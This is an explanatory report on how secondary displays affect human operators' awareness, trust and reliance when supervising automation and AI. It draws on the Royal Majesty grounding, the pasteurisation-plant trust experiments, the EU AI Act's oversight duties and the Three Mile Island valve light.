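# Human oversight of AI systems through secondary displays: the evidence on operator awareness and reliance

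## Supervising automation through a display: awareness, trust and reliance

People supervise many automated systems, as when a ship's officer watches the autopilot or a control-room operator watches a chemical plant run itself. Engineers call this supervisory control. The person sets goals for the system, monitors it and steps in when needed. Supervisors can seldom see the system's workings directly, so designers give them displays that show what it is doing, how reliable its outputs are likely to be or what state it is in. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have asked for decades whether such displays keep supervisors aware and help them rely on a system when they should and not otherwise.

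On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, bound from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. The officers on watch thought they were about 17 miles away. Nobody was hurt, but the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), put the damage and lost revenue at about $7 million.

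The NTSB found that by about 52 minutes out of port, the antenna cable of the ship's satellite-navigation (GPS) receiver had separated at its connection. The receiver had switched to dead reckoning, which estimated the position from speed and heading without correcting for wind, current or sea. The autopilot was not programmed to detect the switch and kept steering by these estimates. It also kept its own dead-reckoned position and, according to the NTSB, would sound a loud alarm if that position and the receiver's were more than 200 metres apart. But because both positions now came from dead reckoning, they could agree even when they were wrong.

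The receiver itself did indicate that its positions no longer came from satellites. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* describes a one-second beep like a wristwatch's and two small marks on the screen, "DR" and "SOL", each about a sixth of the size of the latitude and longitude figures they sat between. The officers presumed that the positions still came from satellites and kept plotting them on their paper chart. The NTSB listed "an inefficient layout of system displays on the bridge" among the causes of the officers' poor performance.

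That screen is a secondary display, which shows the state of the system or process people supervise and is separate from the display on which they do the task or receive the system's output. This is a working definition, because the literature has no settled term. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) used the term "automation state indicators". Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, class monitoring dashboards and warning systems as "oversight technology". Many other authors discuss the same screens in terms of transparency, the extent to which an interface lets a person see a system's actions, reasons, forecasts and uncertainty. Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, reviewed twelve papers on safety-critical systems that mention oversight and found that "transparency", "explainability" and "oversight" overlapped. A search for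 only one of these terms will miss part of the evidence.

The distinction between continuous displays and alarms matters throughout. The position figures on the Royal Majesty's receiver were a continuous state representation, which means they always showed a current value. The 200-metre alarm would have stayed silent until the ship crossed a limit. A continuous display can reveal a slow drift that no alarm is set to detect, but only if someone looks at it.

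### Situation awareness and the out-of-the-loop problem

The officers lacked situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. The engineer Mica Endsley set out these three levels in 1988, and the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) still builds on them. On the Royal Majesty, the first level was seeing the letters "DR". The second was understanding that the satellite fix had been lost and the position was now an estimate. The third was anticipating that the east-northeast wind would push the ship well to the west-southwest of the plotted line. An officer could reach the first level without reaching the second, so evidence that people saw a display is weak evidence that it informed them.

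Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis, which the National Academies cite, found 47 studies, many of them military, in which greater situation awareness predicted better performance. This is a good reason to want aware supervisors but a weaker reason to install any particular display, because a display may raise awareness of one thing by drawing attention from another.

Automation tends to lower awareness. People who have been supervising often perform worse when they take over than people who were in control all along. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem and attribute it to fading skills and a poor grasp of the current situation. Endsley calls a related problem the automation conundrum. As Saghafian and colleagues describe it, the more reliable the automation becomes, the less attention people give it and the less able they are to intervene when it fails.

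*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about process plants, is the classic statement of the difficulty of supervising automation. Bainbridge argues that designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can. Operators keep an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody knew how to automate, and they also have to monitor the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

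Taking over from automation requires skills that monitoring does not exercise. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. Since physical skills decay without use, an expert who has spent years monitoring may now be a novice, yet must take over when the process is already behaving abnormally and demands more skill than usual. Knowledge of the plant also fades without use. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing now. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who must take over from automation within a minute has no time to do this.

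Monitoring is also difficult for people. Vigilance experiments since 1950 had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. The plant therefore needs an automatic alarm, but someone must then notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper problem is that management installed the computer because it makes the decisions better and faster than a person. The person cannot check those decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable, using the same judgement that the computer replaced. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

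Could a better display rescue the monitor? Bainbridge considered this and was doubtful. A screen can show the target values beside the actual ones, which helps a person who is looking at it, but an operator will not watch a screen if the chance of a failure is very low. Good automatic control can also camouflage a fault, by compensating for it until the compensation runs out, so that the variables on the display look normal for most of the time in which a warning would be useful. (This last point implies a remedy that Bainbridge also drew: monitor unusual movements in what the controller is doing, and not only the variable it controls.)

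"Ironies of Automation" is an argument supported by scattered studies, and it does not measure displays. Its half-hour limit on sustained attention applies to a source on which almost nothing happens. A supervisor whose screen changes every second may have the opposite problem, and Bainbridge remarked only that a proliferation of flashing red lights will confuse rather than help. Still, the argument sets the standard of proof for a display designer, who has to show that people keep using the display after months in which it showed nothing wrong.

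### Trust, reliance and calibration

Awareness is what a supervisor knows. Whether the supervisor then lets the system carry on depends partly on trust. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the system act or following its advice. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about the system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and that intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow, which they often do not. An operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence can also cause reliance to differ from trust.

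Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Overtrust is trust above the system's capability, and distrust is trust below it. Lee and See added two properties that matter for displays, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust separates different levels of capability. If a system's accuracy varies between 50% and 99% depending on conditions, and the operator's trust hardly changes, resolution is poor even if average trust is about right. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and modes or to the system as a whole. A ship's officer with high specificity would trust the navigation receiver in satellite mode and doubt it in dead-reckoning mode. Trust also changes with experience, which experiments in a simulated pasteurisation plant traced fault by fault.

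A reassuring display can raise trust in every case without changing the resolution of that trust. To improve resolution, a display has to raise trust when the system is right and lower it when the system is wrong, and such a display is much harder to build.

*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) found no single agreed definition of appropriate trust. One early study defined calibration as the relation between reliance and system reliability, while another, from 1994, defined it as the correspondence between trust and capability. A finding of "better calibration" may therefore concern people's attitudes or their actions, and one can change without the other. In a 1994 experiment described in the review, Bauhs and Cooke gave people information about an expert system. The information helped to calibrate their confidence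 in the system's reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

The usual terms for inappropriate reliance on automation come from Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is overreliance, or relying on a system where it is wrong or beyond its limits. Disuse is neglecting a system that would have helped. They also used "abuse" to describe designers and managers automating functions without regard for what this leaves the operator to do. They listed workload, the system's reliability and consistency, and how salient its state indicators are among the factors that affect how well people monitor automation.

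False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and even a good detector produces many of them when faults are rare. Suppose that a fault is present in one hour out of every thousand, and that an alarm catches 99% of faults but also sounds in 1% of normal hours. Over 100,000 hours, it will catch 99 of the 100 faults and sound falsely in 999 of the 99,900 normal hours. Only about one alarm in eleven is real, so an operator who learns to ignore them is right that most are false.

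Complacency and automation bias, which Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed in 2010, can both lead to misuse of automation. Complacency is a failure of monitoring in which people with competing tasks check the automated one too rarely. Automation bias affects decisions that people make with an aid. They miss a problem because the aid did not flag it (an omission error), or they follow wrong advice (a commission error). Parasuraman and Manzey found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. Neither term implies laziness. On most days it is reasonable to rarely check something that rarely fails, which makes the habit hard to train away.

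### How researchers measure awareness, trust and reliance

In the standard objective test of awareness, the experimenter stops a simulation at a moment the participant cannot predict, blanks the screens and asks questions at each of Endsley's levels. For example, the experimenter might ask what the pressure in the second tank is, whether that is normal, and whether it will cross the limit in the next five minutes. The experimenter then checks the answers against the simulator's record. The method requires a simulator that can be stopped, and the questions may teach people what to look at. It also depends on memory, so an operator who knows where to find a value, and therefore never memorises it, can score badly.

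Eye tracking records how often and how long people look at a display, and how soon they first look after a change, without interrupting their work. Ordinary video can also show where someone was looking. In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its operator was supposed to step in if the system failed and to monitor diagnostic messages on a console screen. The NTSB found that video from inside the car showed the operator looking for an extended period towards a phone at the bottom of the console, then back at the road about one second before the impact. Gaze data are strong evidence that an operator did not look at something, but weak evidence that the operator understood what they did look at. Bainbridge described the same problem with log-keeping, where operators can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

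Takeover time runs from when a person needs to intervene, or is asked to, until they have effective control. In automated driving, people often need about 27 seconds to recover from another task before they take over, according to a 2019 review that Saghafian and colleagues summarise. At 39 miles per hour, the speed at which the Uber car hit the pedestrian, a car covers about 470 metres in 27 seconds and about 17 metres in the one second the operator had. A fast takeover can still be a poor one, so careful studies also score the quality of the action.

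Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire in which people rate statements about how dependable or predictable the system seems. Questionnaires are easy to administer and measure the attitude directly, but they don't measure what people would do. For reliance on advice, it is more informative to report how often people accept correct advice and how often they accept wrong advice, because a single agreement rate combines the two.

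In an invented example, an aid gives an inspector 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The inspector accepts or rejects each one, first with no secondary display, then with display A, then with display B. A decision is correct if the inspector accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice. The last row assumes a loss of 1 unit for each right recommendation rejected (a needless check, say) and 10 units for each wrong one accepted.

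| | No display | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust rating (1 to 7) | 4.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 60 | 68 | 72 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | 8 | 16 | 2 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 72 | 72 | 90 |
| Cost of errors | 100 | 172 | 28 |

Display A raises the inspector's trust rating, and overall agreement with the aid rises from 68 to 84 recommendations, but correct decisions stay at 72. The inspector accepts eight more good recommendations and eight more bad ones. Because accepting a bad recommendation costs more than rejecting a good one, the total cost rises by almost three quarters. Display B leaves the trust rating unchanged but is far better, entirely because of its resolution. With display B the inspector accepts 90% of right advice and 10% of wrong advice, compared with 85% and 80% with display A.

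Studies can easily leave out the baseline of an inspector who accepts everything. That inspector would make 80 correct decisions, more than with no display or with display A, at a cost of 200. Whether inspection improves on this baseline therefore depends on how much each type of error costs, and a study that reports only accuracy cannot settle it.

### Four links from a display to a better outcome

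A secondary display can help only if the displayed value is valid, meaning that it tracks the state it is meant to show. The supervisor must then notice the value, understand it, and act differently as a result, in time to matter. These four conditions are this report's own framework for comparing the cases that follow, and no one has validated them as a model of operator behaviour.

The links form a chain, so their probabilities multiply:

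P(display helps) = P(valid) × P(noticed, if valid) × P(understood, if noticed) × P(timely action, if understood)

The probability of each step is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. If every step succeeds 90% of the time, the display helps in about 66% of the cases where it is needed. Making one step succeed every time raises this only to 73%. A study may therefore find a large gain at one step, such as more glances at the screen, but little or no gain in how often the display helps.

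Validity differs from the other three because an invalid display makes matters worse when people notice, understand and act on it. If they fail to notice or understand a valid display, they are roughly where they would have been without it, apart from the attention it took. The Royal Majesty had both kinds of failure on one small screen. The "DR" mark was accurate, but the officers either did not notice it, did not understand it or did not act on it. The position figures were wrong, and the officers noticed them, plotted them and steered by them.

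The measures can be grouped using the same framework. Checking validity means comparing the displayed value with the true state, which requires no human participants. Eye tracking provides evidence about noticing, freeze-and-ask tests mainly about understanding, and takeover times and acceptance rates about action. A trust questionnaire tests none of the four, which is a reason to give little weight to studies that report only questionnaire results.

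### What counts as human oversight

Research on AI now addresses the same concerns under the name of human oversight. Gaube and colleagues, a group of 20 researchers from computer science, psychology, law and neighbouring fields, defined the term after a 2025 seminar on the subject. They describe human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law indicates that they should. The group judges oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By this measure, display A in the example made oversight worse, regardless of how the inspector felt about it.

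The framework of Gaube and colleagues is close to the four links. For successful monitoring, they require that information is available and that overseers detect the relevant cues and interpret them correctly. For successful intervention, they require an overseer with the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an intervention that is feasible in the circumstances. The main difference is that they treat the quality of cues as part of availability, whereas validity is a separate link in the four, because a readout of an AI model's internal state can be wrong even when it is plentiful and prominent. Their framework also covers action in more detail. An overseer who understands the display perfectly but lacks permission to stop the system has responsibility without the power to prevent harm, and they warn that such arrangements create an illusion of control.

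How much a display must do depends on the purpose of oversight. Gaube and colleagues list three increasingly demanding aims. In a handover, the person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, the person identifies inadequate behaviour and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the person and system together do better than either would alone. Gaube and colleagues also separate real-time oversight of single outputs from slower work, such as a developer watching for a decline in accuracy over weeks, for which a live display may be unsuitable. They tried their documentation template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. The trials revealed gaps in responsibility, but they tested whether the template is usable, so they don't show whether oversight designed this way reduces harm.

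Oversight of this kind is to become a legal duty in the European Union. Article 14 of the AI Act, as consolidated on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or override the output and to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

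The duty about automation bias is the hardest to reconcile with the research. If instructions do not prevent the bias, telling overseers that it exists is unlikely to help much. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, adds that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The organisation that uses the system controls much of that context, such as the workload and the time allowed for each case.

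None of this applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, set the starting date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and at 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by the product-safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

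## How trust and reliance form: the simulated pasteurisation plant

When an overseer decides to stop a system partly depends on how much they trust it. Much of the research on how trust rises and falls goes back to a computer simulation of a juice pasteurisation plant. Bonnie Muir, John Lee and Neville Moray ran experiments on it from the late 1980s, and other researchers have reused the simulation since.

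### The plant and its faults

In the version Lee and Moray used for a 1992 study, the operator ran two pumps and a heater. Juice has to get hot enough to kill microbes but not so hot that it spoils, so the flow and the heating must stay in balance. The operator could run each pump and the heater automatically or by hand. Performance was the plant's total output divided by its total input.

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) reports that participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, rating their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. Faults appeared on trials 26 and 40, when a pump stopped responding accurately to its setting.

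During a fault, the pump kept running but missed the value the operator had set. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, adapted the work for military cockpits, and Lee and Moray both reviewed their report. They list average fault sizes of 15%, 20%, 30% and 35% of the set value. Moray told them that each fault combined a constant error with a random one, so the operator saw the pump fluctuate around the wrong value.

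### What a fault does to trust

Operators' trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a dissertation covering four experiments on the plant, Lee (1992) found that the effects of both transient and continuing faults spread over several trials. Trust also recovered gradually, and in the 1992 study it did not return to its earlier level. When a fault continued, trust fell at first and then rose again as operators came to understand the fault and work around it.

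In two experiments published in 1996, Muir and Moray found that any sign of incompetence in the automation reduced trust, even one that had no effect on the plant's output. Lee and See report that, in these and related experiments, a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large constant error. One plausible reason is that an operator can compensate for a pump that always delivers 20% too little, but not for one whose output varies unpredictably. A fault in one controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar but independent controllers.

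Whether trust recovers fully is less settled. In *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), Jieun Lee (not the John Lee of the original experiments) reprogrammed the plant and repeated Muir and Moray's experiment with 12 male students. Jieun Lee concluded that error-free experience can restore the trust lost to a fault, and cited driving studies that found full recovery. Twelve students are too few to overturn the earlier result, but incomplete recovery is probably not a general rule.

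The finding that failures affect trust more than successes do has held up better. Yang and colleagues gave 75 people an aid for recognising pictures that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. In each of 40 trials, participants answered, saw the aid's recommendation, answered again, learned whether their final answer was correct and rated their trust. The aid's failures changed trust more than its successes did. A wrong recommendation lowered trust more when the participant's final answer was also wrong, and a right one raised it more when the participant had first answered wrongly. The trust ratings therefore partly reflected how participants' own answers turned out rather than the aid's accuracy.

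### The time-series model

Lee and Moray turned these observations into an equation that predicts trust on each trial from what happened on that trial and the one before. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, write it as:

T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t)

- T(t) is the trust rating after trial t, from 1 to 10, and T(t−1) is the rating one trial earlier.
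- P(t) is the plant's performance on trial t, from 0 to 100.
- F(t) is the size of the fault on trial t. The code is 0 for no fault, and 1, 2, 3 or 4 for average errors of 15%, 20%, 30% or 35%.
- A₁ and A₂ are the weights of performance and faults.
- φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ set how much the previous trial's trust, performance and fault still count.
- a(t) is random noise.

Raeth and Reising give the values that Lee and Moray fitted to their data. Putting these in, and leaving out the noise, gives:

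T(t) = 0.57T(t−1) + 0.062P(t) − 0.013P(t−1) − 0.74F(t) + 0.296F(t−1)

The last term has a plus sign because it offsets part of the carry-over, not because an earlier fault made people more trusting. With this term, about 17% of a fault's direct effect remains one trial later, instead of 57%. After that, the remainder shrinks to 57% of its previous size on each trial.

Suppose that a plant normally performs at 80, and that trust has settled at the level the equation gives for that performance, which is 9.11. On trial 2 a pump develops a 30% fault (code 3) and performance drops to 70. On trial 3 everything is normal again. (These inputs are invented; the coefficients are the fitted ones.)

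| Trial | Fault code | Performance | Carried over from last rating | Performance terms | Fault terms | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80 | 5.19 | 3.92 | 0 | 9.11 |
| 2 | 3 | 70 | 5.19 | 3.30 | −2.22 | 6.27 |
| 3 | 0 | 80 | 3.58 | 4.05 | 0.89 | 8.51 |
| 4 | 0 | 80 | 4.85 | 3.92 | 0 | 8.77 |
| 5 | 0 | 80 | 5.00 | 3.92 | 0 | 8.92 |

Trust falls by 2.84 points on trial 2. The fault itself accounts for 2.22 points of the drop and the lost output for only 0.62, which fits Muir and Moray's finding that operators trust a faulty controller less even when the fault does not affect the product. Trust regains most of the loss on trial 3, then recovers the rest more and more slowly.

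The equation always brings trust back to 9.11 eventually after a fault, so it cannot reproduce the incomplete recovery that Lee and Moray observed. If the fault continues while performance stays at 80, trust sinks towards 6.0 and remains there. Real operators regained some trust as they learned to cope, but in the equation they could do so only by improving the plant's performance. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues add that the model does not explain why trust should be a simple weighted sum, and that it is closely tied to this experiment because it needs measured faults and performance. The equation's one-trial memory was an empirical result, as Moray told Raeth and Reising that adding earlier trials did not improve the fit.

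For anyone designing a display, the biggest omission is whether the operator noticed the fault, because F(t) represents only the fault that occurred. In the plant, what occurred and what the operator noticed were probably close, because the operator was working with the pumps. But the officers of the Royal Majesty never realised that the satellite fix was gone. A secondary display makes the operator more likely to notice a change in the system that should affect their trust.

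### Trust compared with self-confidence

Muir and Moray found a strong positive correlation between operators' trust in automation and their use of it. Operators used automation they trusted and switched to manual control when they distrusted it. Lee and Moray proposed that this choice depends both on trust in the automatic controller and on self-confidence, meaning the operator's confidence in controlling the plant manually, because manual control only appeals to operators who think they can manage it.

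Suppose two operators both rate their trust in the automatic pump at 6 out of 10, but one rates their own manual control at 8 and the other at 4. On this account, the first will tend to run the pump by hand and the second to leave it on automatic. The same comparison can lead people to use automation they know to be poor. In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) summarise research on the plant in which participants turned to unreliable automation when conditions, such as a fault, became too hard to manage manually.

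In his dissertation, John Lee tested the idea with a second time-series model, which predicted how much operators used the three automatic controllers. Trust and self-confidence, together with a fixed bias for each individual, explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in use. That is a very good fit for human behaviour, though giving each person their own bias makes a good fit easier to achieve. The better evidence is that a further experiment with different faults produced the same pattern, and that the fitted biases corresponded to people's general attitudes towards automation.

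Self-confidence can be as badly calibrated as trust. Lee and See describe a 1993 study in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system that was based on their behaviour and performed exactly as well. A display that showed only the automation's accuracy would do little for such people, because they misjudge their own performance.

Responsibility may also affect reliance. In *The dynamics of trust comparing humans to automation* (2000), Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan let participants hand control of a pump in a pasteurisation plant to either an automatic controller or what they believed was another operator, which was actually the same controller. Trust was more strongly related to handing over control when participants thought the partner was a machine. Lee and See suggest that people feel solely responsible when working with automation but share responsibility when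 working with a colleague.

Whether operators use the automation also affects how much they trust it. An operator who has switched the pump to manual can no longer see how the automatic controller would perform, which Lee and See offer as one reason why trust did not recover fully. Small differences in initial trust can then grow, because an operator who engages the automation and sees it work trusts it more, while one who stays in manual doesn't get that evidence. Drivers can be similarly slow to return to cruise control after it starts working properly again. In principle, a display could let people judge the automation without using it, by showing what the automatic controller would be doing while they are in charge.

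### What trust rests on

If trust responds to what people learn about a system, the kind of information they get matters. Lee and See, building on distinctions Lee and Moray drew in 1992, identify three bases of trust. Performance is what the automation does, including its current and past reliability. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether its current use matches their intent.

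People also infer one basis of trust from another. An operator who sees a controller perform well for weeks may conclude that its method is sound, and one who understands the method can estimate how it will perform in untried conditions. Trust that rests on only one basis tends to be fragile. In the simulated plant, a change in performance mainly affected ratings of the performance dimension, while a fault had its largest effect on ratings of process. A faulty pump apparently made operators doubt how the controller worked, beyond any doubts about its output.

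A live display can most directly inform operators about a system's performance and process. For performance, it might show past accuracy, the gap between a pump's setting and its actual flow, or, as in some aids for pilots, the system's confidence in its current advice. For process, Lee and See recommend showing intermediate results in a form operators can understand. The "DR" mark on the Royal Majesty's receiver was process information because it indicated how the receiver was calculating the position. Purpose seldom changes from minute to minute, so training and documentation can cover most of it. However, a display could show whether the present situation is one the designers had in mind, since that does change.

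Muir and Moray's work suggests that the order in which people receive this information matters. Muir had predicted that trust in a machine would grow as trust in a person does, first from its predictability, then from its dependability and finally from faith that it will cope with the unknown. The experiments found the reverse, with faith most important at the start. Lee and See's explanation is that operators had read a description of what the automation was for before they saw it do anything. Jieun Lee's replication found neither order. Dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout, and it was again when the participants were engineering students. Designing a display around any fixed sequence of stages is therefore unsafe.

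The balance between the three bases may also differ in the workplace. Balfe and colleagues observed experienced railway signallers at four British control centres for 90 minutes each and compared what they did with their answers to a trust questionnaire. The signallers supervised software that sets routes for trains, and they could let it run, constrain it or act before it did. The software did not show which route it would set next. Laboratory studies usually find that reliability and competence matter most for trust, but here the strongest dimension was understanding what the automation was doing and why. This is probably because safety-critical equipment has to be highly reliable before it is installed, so its reliability varies little. If so, the pasteurisation experiments, which used novices and frequent faults, will overstate the value of displaying performance and understate the value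 of displaying process.

More information of either kind does not guarantee better trust. Lee and See cite studies in which realistic imagery made people rely more on an aid's cues, and detailed pictures made pilots more likely to follow advice blindly. They also cite an experiment in which the brightness of each source on a screen indicated its reliability, and participants gave more weight to the reliable sources. Of these features, only the brightness coding improved the resolution of people's trust.

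### When reliance moves and trust does not

In the simulated plant, trust and use mostly rose and fell together once self-confidence was taken into account. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) found an exception in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*. Participants recruited online judged whether images of blue and orange squares, in a ratio of 51 to 49, contained more blue or more orange. They gave an initial answer, saw an automated aid's recommendation and then gave a final answer. Over six blocks of 50 trials, the aid's reliability either rose from 50% to 100% or fell from 100% to 50%, in steps of ten percentage points. Participants rated their trust and self-confidence every ten trials.

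Holland and colleagues measured what they call dependence. When the aid's answer differed from a participant's first answer, they recorded whether the participant switched to the aid's answer, and dependence was the share of these cases in which the participant did. They recruited 139 people and excluded those whose first answers were so inaccurate that they had probably not engaged with the task. This left 80 participants for the analysis, 40 in each group.

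Trust ratings did not differ between the groups or change over the blocks, and they showed no sign of diverging (p = 0.74 for the interaction). Self-confidence did not change either. Dependence, however, rose as reliability rose in one group and fell as reliability fell in the other (p < 0.001 for the interaction). The changes were modest, with a rise of about two percentage points per block in the first group and a fall of about three in the second, and neither trend was statistically significant on its own.

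Final accuracy tracked the aid's reliability much more strongly, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that participants adjusted their use of the aid, because accuracy can rise with reliability even if they don't. Suppose a participant's first answers are right 70% of the time, and the participant switches in exactly half of all disagreements, whatever the aid's record. If the aid's errors are independent of the participant's, final accuracy is 60% when the aid is 50% reliable and 85% when it is perfect. In an earlier experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues, which Holland and colleagues set out to extend, accuracy was the only evidence of reliance. Trust declined in both groups while accuracy followed reliability, so the experiment shows that people were using the aid but not that they were adjusting their use.

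The direct measure of dependence avoids this problem but may have a subtler one. As the aid improves, more of its disagreements with participants occur on trials where their first answer was wrong. If people feel less sure on those trials, they will switch more often, even if they have learned nothing about the aid. The experiment therefore shows that behaviour can change when ratings do not, but it does not establish that participants sensed the aid's reliability without reporting it.

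Holland and colleagues suspect that the ratings stayed the same when the aid went from perfect to useless, or from useless to perfect, because participants lacked the feedback to judge their own performance. Participants also had little basis for judging the aid. Yang and colleagues' participants learned after every trial whether their final answer was correct, and their trust changed with each success and failure. Operators of the plant could see a pump miss its setting. These experiments differ in many other ways, but comparing them suggests that trust follows reliability when people can see evidence of reliability. Supplying that evidence is a large part of a secondary display's purpose.

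### What trust ratings miss in a display study

Trust ratings alone would have shown no effect in Holland and colleagues' data, although behaviour had shifted. Such ratings are at least as likely to suggest a change in behaviour where there is none. If a new display raises operators' trust from 5 to 7 but they rate their manual skill at 8, they may keep working by hand exactly as before. Asking them to rate their self-confidence as well would add only one question. Measures of behaviour can also mislead. Holland and colleagues counted switches towards the aid whether or not the aid was right, which would not distinguish better judgement from greater deference.

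Measured trust also depends on when the questionnaire is given. In the worked example, it would record trust of 6.3 after trial 2 and 8.9 after trial 5, with the same person, plant and fault. Many studies measure trust only once, at the end. Longer-term changes are even harder to detect. Renata and Lee note in *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams* that studies of how individual and team trust converge typically last only hours or days.

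Muir and Moray found that the more operators trusted the automation, the less they monitored it. In the last experiment in John Lee's dissertation, operators likewise checked untrusted controllers more often. High trust ratings may therefore be a warning sign, because a display that raises trust may lead people to look at it less.

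## The safety parameter display in nuclear control rooms

Operators of the simulated plant could see a pump miss its setting, but operators of a real plant often have to rely on instrument readings. If a reading is wrong, they may go on trusting equipment that has already failed, as happened on 28 March 1979 at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. Afterwards the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required every nuclear control room in the country to have a secondary display summarising the plant's safety.

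### The valve light at Three Mile Island

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island was a pressurised-water reactor. Pumps pushed water through the core at a pressure high enough to keep the water from boiling, and a tank called the pressuriser, which held both water and steam, controlled that pressure. Just after 4 a.m. the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The coolant heated up, and a relief valve on top of the pressuriser opened as designed to let off pressure. The valve should have closed thirteen seconds into the accident, but it stuck open, and coolant escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

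A light on the control panel indicated that the valve had closed. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* found that the light showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close. The operators relied on the light and did not heed other signs of a leak. The commission also reported that the plant had installed the light after the valve stuck open a year earlier. The light did not show that the valve had stuck open again.

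The light showed the command sent to the valve, so it was not a valid indicator of the valve's position, which the operators needed to know. Command and position agree whenever the valve works, so if a valve obeys 99 of every 100 commands to close, a light wired this way is right 99% of the time but detects none of the failures. An operator who knew about the wiring could have discounted the light, but would still have had no direct reading of the valve's position.

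A second reading also misled the crew. They judged how much water the whole system held from the water level in the pressuriser, and their training had taught them not to let the system fill up completely. The level rose early on, at first because a pump was adding water faster than the valve let it out, and then also because the coolant expanded as it heated up again. The operators concluded that there was too much water and, about five minutes into the accident, cut the emergency injection from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Within about a minute the coolant began to boil. Steam in the reactor then pushed water up into the pressuriser, so the gauge correctly showed a rising level there while the reactor was losing water. In the first 100 minutes about 32,000 gallons escaped, an average of 320 gallons a minute. The Kemeny Commission concluded that full injection would have prevented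 damage to the core even with the valve stuck open.

Other instruments pointed to the leak. The pipe leading from the valve reached 285°F, and one emergency procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve. But the crew dismissed the reading because a slight leak had kept the pipe hot for some time; the shift supervisor had seen 198°F in earlier logs. More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. One operator, Craig Faust, later testified that he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel. The printer that recorded the alarms fell more than an hour behind.

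Two lights in the same room correctly showed that valves on the emergency feedwater lines were closed, but nobody noticed the lights. A maintenance tag covered one, and no one knows why the operator missed the other. Faust found the closed valves and opened them after eight minutes, but the delay had no significant effect on the outcome.

### Five safety functions on one display

An NRC task force on the lessons of the Three Mile Island accident concluded that plants should install safety parameter display systems, according to *Experience in the review of utility control room design review*. *Safety parameter display systems* reports that the NRC approved the system for all nuclear plants in November 1980. The NRC settled the requirements in *Clarification of TMI Action Plan Requirements* (1983).

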